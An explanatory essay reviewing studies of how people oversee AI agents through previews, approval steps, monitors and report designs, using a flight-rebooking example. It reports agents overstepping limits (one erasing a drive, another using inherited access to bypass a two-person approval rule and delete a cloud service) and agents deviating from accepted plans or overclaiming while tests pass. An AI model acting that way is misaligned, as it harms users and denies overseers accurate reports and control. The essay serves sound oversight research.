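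Whether a user can undo an action can depend on how the software carries it out. Google's Antigravity agent erased a user's drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. If the agent had moved the files to the recycle bin instead, the user might have restored them in a few minutes. Some email programs hold each message for a few seconds after the user presses "send" so that the user can still cancel it.

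People seem to care about this difference. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students completed five everyday tasks with OpenClaw and rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each one.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
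| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the right file for a graded submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students commented that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One had told the agent to send the message but still expected it to pause first. The student could want both, because someone who asks for an email has not yet read what will go out under their name.

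Students were least interested in approving the agent's actions for the graded submission, even though it had the highest stakes. The agent only identified a file, so students could check its choice before submitting anything. High stakes alone don't explain why students wanted to approve actions. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of irreversibility and of another person seeing the result, because the email involved both. The email also had the lowest rating for success, which may explain part of the drop in trust.

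None of the students had used OpenClaw before, so their wish for approval could fade with practice, as it seems to among experienced Claude Code users who turn on automatic approval. The ratings also measure only what the students wanted, and an approval step might satisfy them without helping them catch more mistakes.

### Acting and recommending in an online shop

*When Interfaces “Act for You”* (2026) reports an experiment on how people respond when an assistant acts instead of recommending. Seventy-two people each completed three short tasks with a chat assistant in a simulated online shop, where they spent no real money. In some tasks the assistant only recommended a product, coupon or delivery option, and the participant did the clicking. In others it filled the cart, applied the coupon and chose the delivery option itself, and the participant could undo or edit its choices.

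Half the participants saw only brief messages about what the assistant recommended or had done. The other half also saw a preview of the planned actions and a short reason for them.

| | Brief messages, recommends | Brief messages, acts | Preview and reasons, recommends | Preview and reasons, acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.97 | 3.61 | 4.52 | 5.12 |
| Felt control | 4.59 | 4.03 | 4.68 | 4.83 |
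| Unease | 3.72 | 4.44 | 3.24 | 3.88 |
| Tasks with an override | 33% | 57% | 31% | 56% |
| Seconds per task | 177 | 150 | 180 | 150 |

Among people who saw brief messages, having the assistant act lowered their trust by 0.35 points and their sense of control by 0.61 points, and saved about 26 seconds per task. These estimates adjust for the task and the order of the conditions. Among people who saw the preview, trust was about 0.6 points higher when the assistant acted than when it didn't, and their sense of control was about the same, so on average the preview removed both losses.

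The results for unease were different. Having the assistant act rather than only recommend raised unease by 0.75 points among people who saw brief messages. When the assistant only recommended, the preview lowered unease by 0.48 points. (A sentence in the paper's abstract seems to state that the preview increased unease, but the results show a decrease.) The preview did not significantly change how much unease rose when the assistant acted. People who understood what the assistant was doing could still dislike having it act for them.

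The sizes of these effects are doubtful. The paper describes five-point scales but reports an average trust score of 5.12, so either the description or the numbers must be wrong.

The odds that a participant would override the assistant were about three times as high when it acted as when it only made a recommendation (odds ratio 3.03, 95% interval 1.34 to 6.88). Part of this increase may be mechanical, because a shopper can ignore an unwanted recommendation but has to remove an unwanted item from the cart, which counts as an override.

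The preview had no reliable effect on overrides. Its odds ratio was 0.92, with an interval from 0.41 to 2.07, so it might have halved or doubled the odds of an override. It's also unclear whether more or fewer overrides would have been better. An override is good supervision if it removes a wrong item, but clients may also remove suitable items because of underreliance or a change of mind. The researchers did not distinguish these cases, and they leave experiments with deliberate failures to future work.

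Eye tracking showed that people with the preview looked at the updated cart or controls 0.52 seconds after the assistant acted, compared with 0.85 seconds without it. They also looked back and forth between the chat and the controls about 9 times per task instead of 13. The researchers interpret this as more efficient checking, but it could equally mean that people checked less because the preview had reassured them. There is no way to tell without known errors in the cart.

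### Felt control and actual control

The shopping experiment shows why people's sense of control is a poor measure of the control they have. The assistant changed the cart automatically for both groups, and both had the same options to undo or edit the changes. Yet people who saw the preview rated their control 0.8 points higher. They may have been better able to use those options because they understood more, but the rating doesn't show whether they were. A direct measure would be the share of wrong items that participants removed before checkout.

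Even a very small amount of control can make people more willing to use an automated system. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to forecast students' scores on a standardised test, relying either on a statistical model or only on their own judgement. In one experiment, fewer than half chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about 70% when they could adjust them slightly. People were about as willing to use the model when they could change its forecasts by only two percentile points as when they could make larger changes. The model's forecasts were off by an average of 17.5 points, so a two-point change could correct only a small part of a typical error.

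This helped the participants, because the model's forecasts were better than theirs. But a provider of a poor service could use the same effect to attract clients. If Maya can pick her seat and meal on a flight that lands too late, she may feel more involved in the booking but still be unable to change the arrival time.

Trust and people's sense of control can also move in opposite directions. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, surveyed 1,198 people in the UK, who read hypothetical descriptions of how the government handles taxes, welfare claims and bail decisions. Descriptions of AI doing the work with clear benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 compared with descriptions of officials doing it, but they also raised people's sense of losing control by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale.

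Other respondents read about the same benefits and one of three drawbacks: the government could no longer manage without AI, people could not fully challenge its decisions, or nobody could see how it reached them. Each drawback reduced trust below the level for human officials. The average sense of losing control rose from 4.14 for human officials to between 5.36 and 5.43.

The first comparison changed both who did the work and how favourably the text described it, so the rise in trust may have come from the promised benefits rather than the use of AI. The survey also measured control with broad statements, such as whether "anonymous forces" make the decisions that affect people's lives. Reading a description changed how people felt but not how much power they had over their taxes, which is a reason not to take such ratings as evidence about control itself.

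### Approving a plan

A better test of control is whether the service does what the client told it to do. Felder and colleagues tested this with Waypoint, their system for reviewing a coding agent's plan. Waypoint presents the plan as a document that marks the agent's assumptions, its main decisions and the checks it will run. The developer can comment on any part, reject an assumption, edit the text or add a requirement, and the agent revises the plan in response. The agent doesn't start changing code until the developer accepts the plan.

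Sixteen developers each planned two new features for a bookmarking app. They planned one with Waypoint and the other by discussing the plan in a chat, using the built-in plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Agents then implemented all 32 accepted plans without further help.

| | Built-in plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Felt control (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 4.13 |
| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.88 |
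| Average time reviewing and revising | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Requests to correct or add behaviour | 7 | 15 |
| Developers' requirements that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

Developers felt more in control with Waypoint, and the last row suggests that they were. Agents followed 94% of the requirements that developers added to Waypoint plans and 61% of those they added to ordinary plans. But the two sets of requirements were different, and six of the seven that agents ignored under the built-in mode concerned tests, final checks or working in small steps. Waypoint also instructed the agent to check its work against the plan and record evidence, which could account for some of the difference even if the developers' review added nothing.

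Felder and colleagues also quizzed the developers and found no significant difference in understanding, even though the developers were more willing to authorise the Waypoint plans. The quiz had only three questions, and two were about the app's existing code, so it could have missed a better understanding of the plan itself.

All 32 implementations passed the researchers' tests of the required features, but so did 16 for which the agent had no plan, so the review did not improve the test results. The tests covered only part of the work, though. One implementation under the built-in mode passed them all even though the agent had left out the planned changes to the website and the mobile app.

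Accepting a plan does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. One developer using Waypoint required the server to set the order of a list. The accepted plan explicitly excluded setting the order later in the browser, but the agent did so anyway. The developers never saw the finished code, so they could not have noticed.

A plan can also look sound and still be wrong. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), an experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 248 people used agents for six everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying by credit card. The agents wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation, with people involved at both stages. The agents could work well when the plan was good and people helped carry it out where necessary. But the researchers warn that users can "easily mistrust" agents whose plans seem plausible. Felder and colleagues take this to mean that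 people trust such plans when they shouldn't.

Maya's agent might propose to search for flights, choose the cheapest with one stop, cancel the old ticket and book the new one. She could catch the risky decision to cancel before booking by reading this plan, but not the late arrival, because the agent has not picked a flight yet. She can catch that only if she sees the actual booking before the agent pays.

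### When a preview is a real safeguard

*Seeing without Knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) argues that seeing inside a system is not enough to hold it accountable. People who see how a system works may not understand it, and those who do may be unable to change it. Large disclosures can make the important details hard to find, and a system can change after someone has inspected it. If nobody has the power to act on what is disclosed, disclosure may only make people more cynical.

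This criticism applies to many reports that clients receive, including a truthful log of a non-refundable booking. The log can still be useful if someone else has the power Maya lacks, such as a card company that can reverse the payment or a court that can award damages.

A preview with an approval step avoids much of the problem because the client receives the information and can refuse. The preview also arrives while the client can still avoid the whole loss, L in the checking rule.

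The cost of approvals depends on how many steps need them. Suppose a booking takes 40 steps and Maya spends 30 seconds approving each one. If she values that time at $0.25, approving every step costs her $10. In the earlier example, one booking in ten is wrong, she catches 40% of the errors, and each caught error saves $200, so the approvals save her an average of only $8 per booking. But only two steps, paying for the new ticket and cancelling the old one, are hard to undo. Approving just those two costs $0.50 and still saves $8 if errors are as visible there as anywhere else. Fewer requests should also reduce approval fatigue.

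Maya's approval protects her only if the software takes the preview from the purchase it is about to submit, showing the airline, arrival time, baggage rule and price. If the agent writes its own description instead, such as "a flight that suits your schedule", she is approving that description rather than the purchase. The software also has to block the payment until she agrees, and ask again if the price or the flight changes.

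Approval steps can fail when an agent has enough access to bypass them. Wang and colleagues describe Amazon's Kiro agent, which inherited an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned to fix a bug. This access let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It deleted and recreated part of a cloud service, which then went offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Mateescu (2026), in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, argues that clients should be able to limit what they authorise and later suspend or revoke that authority. Such a limit would have to apply to the agent separately from the person whose access it uses, since an agent with a person's full access can do whatever that person could.

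None of these experiments directly tested whether previews help people stop wrong actions. Researchers could test this by having an agent prepare bookings and emails, some with known errors, and letting some clients preview and refuse them. They could then compare how many wrong and right actions each group let through.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets requirements for human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, monitor them and stay alert to the risk of relying on them too much. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control. These requirements largely match Passi and Singh's four needs.

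The duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The list of high-risk uses does not include booking travel, so Article 14 would probably not cover Maya's agent. Where Article 14 does apply, the power to intervene belongs to whoever oversees the system. For a loan decision, that is likely to be a bank employee, not the rejected applicant.

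## Report designs that prompt checking, and what they cost

Being able to refuse a booking helps a client little if nothing prompts them to check the arrival time. To encourage checking, researchers have tried designs that interrupt people at the moment of decision, make the evidence quicker to inspect, or show choices people had not thought about. Most of these designs take extra time or effort, which clients delegate tasks to avoid.

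### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgement so that the person thinks it through. Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both, but in a quarter of the meals it missed the main source of carbohydrates.

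Some designs showed the advice and an explanation at once. The three forcing designs added a step:

- The participant had to click a button to see the advice.
- The participant answered alone, then saw the advice and could revise the answer.
- The participant waited 30 seconds for the advice while a message indicated that the AI was processing the image.

| Ingredient chosen for removal when the AI was wrong | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
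|---|---|---|
| The AI's wrong choice | 64% | 48% |
| A different wrong choice | 27% | 26% |
| The right choice | 8% | 27% |

People without AI help chose correctly for 49% of these meals, so the forcing designs reversed a little under half of the drop in accuracy that the bad advice caused. The three designs did not differ significantly from each other.

Over all the meals, however, people chose the right ingredient about equally often with the forcing designs (57%) and without them (56%), so they must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The published averages imply that they chose correctly for about 67% of those meals with the forcing designs and 72% without. This 5-point loss when the AI is right and the 19-point gain when it is wrong cancel out if the AI is right about 79% of the time. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, the forcing designs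 would lower their accuracy by about 2.6 points. This estimate is rough because it comes from rounded averages, but it suggests that a reliable service should use these designs only for results that are likely to be wrong or where a mistake would be serious.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also rated these designs slightly lower on trust and on wanting to use the system, but those differences were not significant. Participants who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse on the meals it got wrong, and this correlation is the evidence that people dislike what helps them.

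The benefit was also uneven. Among people who enjoy demanding mental work, the share who chose both the right ingredient to remove and the right replacement despite wrong advice rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. Both groups became better at choosing what to remove.

Results for written work are weaker. Ashktorab and colleagues had company employees answer personnel questions using a reference document and an AI draft. Half the drafts contained hallucinations, meaning plausible statements that the document did not support. Depending on their group, participants had to write their own answer first, read the document first, or use a display that highlighted passages similar to the draft. These designs improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the harm from hallucinated drafts. With only 34 people divided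 among three designs, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

Answering first is the least practical step for a delegated service, because Maya would have to search for flights herself. A short pause before she can accept a booking would burden her less, but it would give her no guidance on what to look for.

### Adjusting the prompt to the client's trust

Interrupting everyone wastes the time of people who are already careful. In *Adjust for Trust*, participants learned after each question whether the AI was right, then rated their trust in it from 0 to 10. Doctors whose first diagnosis differed from the AI's accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

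The researchers then varied the assistance according to trust. When trust was below 5, the AI gave reasons for its answer. When trust was above 8, it gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. They tested this with a real language model and two groups of 30 people who answered science questions.

| | Same assistance throughout | Assistance varied with trust |
|---|---|---|
| Underreliance when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
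| Overreliance when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

In earlier experiments with a simulated AI, showing the same explanations all the time helped less and sometimes made decisions worse. A compulsory ten-second pause also reduced overreliance when trust was high. A ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not win back people whose trust was low.

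A service would need to know how much its client trusts it. The researchers tried to infer trust from the history of each person's answers and the AI's, but their best estimates had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the trust people reported, and often missed very high or low trust. Asking Maya for a rating after every booking would give her another chore. High trust may also be justified. A provider that knew when clients were doubtful could use persuasive explanations to get them to accept bad work, and the researchers warn against using trust estimates to manipulate people.

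### Making evidence quicker to inspect

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) tried to make agents' answers easier to check. They first examined 96 records of agents working on websites. On average, an agent took 12 steps and visited five pages, but a person needed only about three of those steps and two of those pages to verify the answer.

The HANSEL system uses a language model to select those pages. HANSEL then reopens each one as the agent left it, with the same search terms and filters, and highlights the relevant parts in red. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but searched in Highland Park, Michigan. A user can see the wrong location on the page, type "Detroit" and get new results without setting the student filter and price order again. An ordinary link might open the site without these settings.

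Fourteen participants each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, and had up to five minutes per answer. They used HANSEL for four and a display with source links for the other four. Both displays included the full log, and participants could search the web.

| | Source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers when the agent was right | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Correct final answers when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
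| Average time for correctly completed tasks | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |
| "Helped me identify potential problems" (1 to 5) | 2.57 | 4.00 |

The counts are calculated from the published percentages. HANSEL saved time and effort, but its small advantage in accuracy was not significant. Confidence rose much more clearly than accuracy. With the requirement display for Magentic-UI, people's confidence in the wrong results they accepted also rose. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were correct.

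The time saving may have come partly from fewer independent searches. Participants finished half of their successful checks without leaving HANSEL, but only 2 of 42 without leaving the other display. HANSEL's selection missed about 14% of the pages that the researchers considered necessary, and a client who looks only at the selection won't see them. An empty selection can still be useful, because when an agent answers from memory without visiting a relevant page, the missing evidence is easy to notice.

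### Selecting the decisions worth checking

A tool such as FaithDetector, which checks the claims in a report, can't flag a decision that the report never mentions. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, studied monitors that look for such decisions in the agent's log or code. A monitor here is another language model, which lists the decisions a person should verify and the evidence for each. To test monitors, the researchers built AgentMonBench, which has three sets of 100 software cases:

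- In SpecGAP, they deleted requirements from a task's description. The monitor has to notice what the code does that the description no longer specifies.
- In SilentSwap, they changed what the code does in ways that its existing tests don't detect. One change scored answers by similar meaning instead of an exact match.
- In FeedbackTrace, they took real sessions and cut each one off just before the user objected to something. In one, the agent's clean-up risked deleting data that the user wanted to keep.

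They also developed the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, which groups each request in a log with the actions and responses that followed, links related groups, and records the source of every item. The monitor reads the graph instead of the raw log.

In FeedbackTrace, the eight monitors found at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions when they read the raw log, and in 37% to 61% when they used the graph. Every monitor did better with the graph, but even the best missed the evidence in about four sessions out of ten. With raw logs, the average success rate for three of the monitors fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. FeedbackTrace contains only decisions that a user noticed, so monitors might do worse on decisions that users tend to miss.

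The researchers then added the method to Codex and tried it on five research tasks adapted from documented problems. On each task, Codex disclosed a problem that it had not disclosed without the method. In one, checks of a connection to an online service had passed because the software reused a stored response instead of contacting the service.

These experiments measured what the monitors found, but not what clients did with the findings. A short list of decisions gives clients less to read, but it could lead them to assume that anything left off it is safe. A list full of harmless decisions could also cause approval fatigue.

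### Showing choices the request left open

*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat meant to bring such choices to the user's attention while the agent is still working. It lists decisions the user's request did not specify, such as the formula an app uses to calculate how many dishes a party needs, and suggests ideas to explore. Users can ask Sidecar questions and use it to draft their next instruction, but it cannot change the agent's work directly.

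Sixteen employees of a large technology company made either simple web tools or short videos, once with Sidecar and once without. The typical wait was a little over a minute.

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent in other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Considered alternatives they would not have thought of (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
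| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Six participants using Sidecar discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One saw what kind of game it was building and intervened. Without Sidecar, the same person had understood what the agent was doing only after seeing the finished screen. Discovering unwanted decisions early can save the client time and the cost of unwanted work.

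Other suggestions were a burden. One designer wanted to know about the agent's choice of fonts and spacing, but received details of an algorithm that she had deliberately left to it. Another participant felt caught in a loop of thinking ever further ahead. The researchers did not measure whether the finished tools and videos were better. Staying involved in the task is also a mixed benefit, since a client may have delegated it to do something else.

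*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that shows, after the agent has finished, what it could have done differently. In one example, a teacher's agent prices aquarium tickets for a school trip. Like the agent in the Magentic-UI study, it makes an assumption about where the visitors live, in this case that every child is a state resident. The price matches the website, so the teacher finds nothing wrong when checking the agent's steps, and has to pay a surcharge on arrival.

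The researchers tested the idea with 48 novice analysts, who knew some statistics but not enough to produce such a set of alternatives themselves. Participants considered two questions, one of which was whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. For each question, the researchers had nine defensible analyses, whose results ranged from negative to positive. Participants saw only the lowest or highest result for one question, and either three or all nine results for the other, with the choices behind each. They stated their beliefs before and after, and the researchers calculated:

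Weight of advice = (final belief − initial belief) / (displayed result − initial belief)

If someone first estimates an effect of 0, sees a result of 10 and revises their estimate to 6, they have given the result a weight of 0.6. Participants who saw alternatives gave the extreme result 0.28 less weight (interval 0.15 to 0.41), a standardised effect of −0.63. Their final beliefs were also closer to the middle of the nine results, but they were hardly less certain of those beliefs.

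Participants spent 138 seconds longer reviewing when they saw alternatives, and they found both the task and its presentation more demanding. Even so, about two thirds preferred the display with alternatives. Seeing nine results instead of three had no clear further benefit. When the researchers asked what participants would try next, only six people named a specific alternative, so most clients probably won't think of one without help.

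The researchers chose extreme results for the comparison, and a typical single result would have misled people less. There was no correct answer, so the study can't show that the alternatives made anyone's beliefs more accurate. Human experts had specified the nine analyses, whereas an agent would have to find reasonable alternatives itself, which takes more computing and could fail.

### A booking report rewritten

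Maya's original message read "Rebooked your flight, saved $60". The version below is an untested illustration that borrows from these designs. In this example, the wedding begins at 2 pm on Saturday and the airline allows free cancellation until midnight tonight.

| Part | What Maya reads | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Done | Cancelled the old ticket, which landed at 11:30 am. Booked one that lands at 4:00 pm. Saved $60. | Both airline confirmations and the card receipt, with links |
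| Not done | Did not compare the arrival time with your calendar. Did not open the baggage rules. | The log, compared with a fixed list of checks for flights |
| Assumed | Any arrival time on Saturday is acceptable. You have no bag to check in. | The agent's list of choices you left open |
| Alternative | A flight that lands at 11:50 am costs $45 more. | The saved search results, with a link |
| Last change | You can cancel free of charge until 11:59 pm tonight. After that there is no refund. | The airline's fare rules, with a link |

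Maya can spot the mistake from this report even if the agent doesn't know about the wedding, because she knows when the wedding starts and the two arrival times are next to each other. She can also see the deadline for avoiding the loss and an alternative she could choose. The same information would be even more useful in a preview before the agent paid.

The software should fill in what was not done, because an agent that overclaims would leave that part empty. The assumptions are harder to get right because the agent has to recognise that it made a choice, and the monitors in AgentMonBench often missed important choices. An empty assumptions row could therefore falsely reassure Maya.

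Suppose the longer report takes her 40 more seconds to read, which costs about 33 cents at the value she puts on her time. If each caught error saves $200, the report breaks even if it helps her catch one more error in every 600 bookings. This assumes that she keeps reading, but she will probably stop noticing the line about checked bags if fifty reports in a row include it. The service could ask about baggage once, remember her answer and mention it only when something differs.

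### Why ratings can favour the weaker design

A report that reveals more errors can make the service look worse. Suppose Maya's agent makes 100 bookings, of which ten are wrong, and she could have received either report:

| | Short summary | Longer report |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time per booking | 5 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Wrong bookings she catches | 1 | 6 |
| Wrong bookings she accepts | 9 | 4 |

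If the provider surveys her before the undetected mistakes cause any trouble, the agent will seem to have made one mistake if she read the short summary and six if she read the longer report, which also takes longer to check. She could reasonably rate the short summary higher, although it led her to accept more than twice as many mistakes.

Ratings are better evidence of whether people will use a design than of whether it improves their judgement. With HANSEL, participants' ratings for help in identifying problems rose by 1.43 points out of 5, but they corrected only two more of the 28 wrong answers. A highly rated design can still be good, since HANSEL saved time and most people in the Path Maps study preferred the more demanding display.

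People also have to be willing to use a report that prompts checking. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* says that professionals may accept extra steps when the stakes are high, but users of consumer applications typically abandon systems that demand mental effort. If Maya switches off a report that would have halved the errors she accepts, she gets no benefit from it.

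The evidence for the newer designs comes from single sessions with 14, 16 and 48 people. Five of Sidecar's participants said its novelty had affected how much they engaged with it. HANSEL's participants knew they had to submit correct answers, and a researcher was present throughout. Any of these designs might have less effect by the hundredth task, when the highlights and cards have become familiar.

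None of the studies of HANSEL, Sidecar and Path Maps compared its design with an agent that asks questions before acting. Maya could answer "When do you need to arrive?" in ten seconds, and the agent could rule out the late flight. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues argue that asking about every open choice would be too burdensome, and that people may not know their preferences until they see the options. Their argument is good when applied to data analysis, where an agent can run nine versions without harming anyone, but weaker for a purchase that is hard to reverse and depends on two or three important preferences. Researchers could test this by giving similar clients an agent that asks a few questions first, one that shows alternatives afterwards, or one that does both. They could then compare the total time clients spend and the number of wrong results they are left with.
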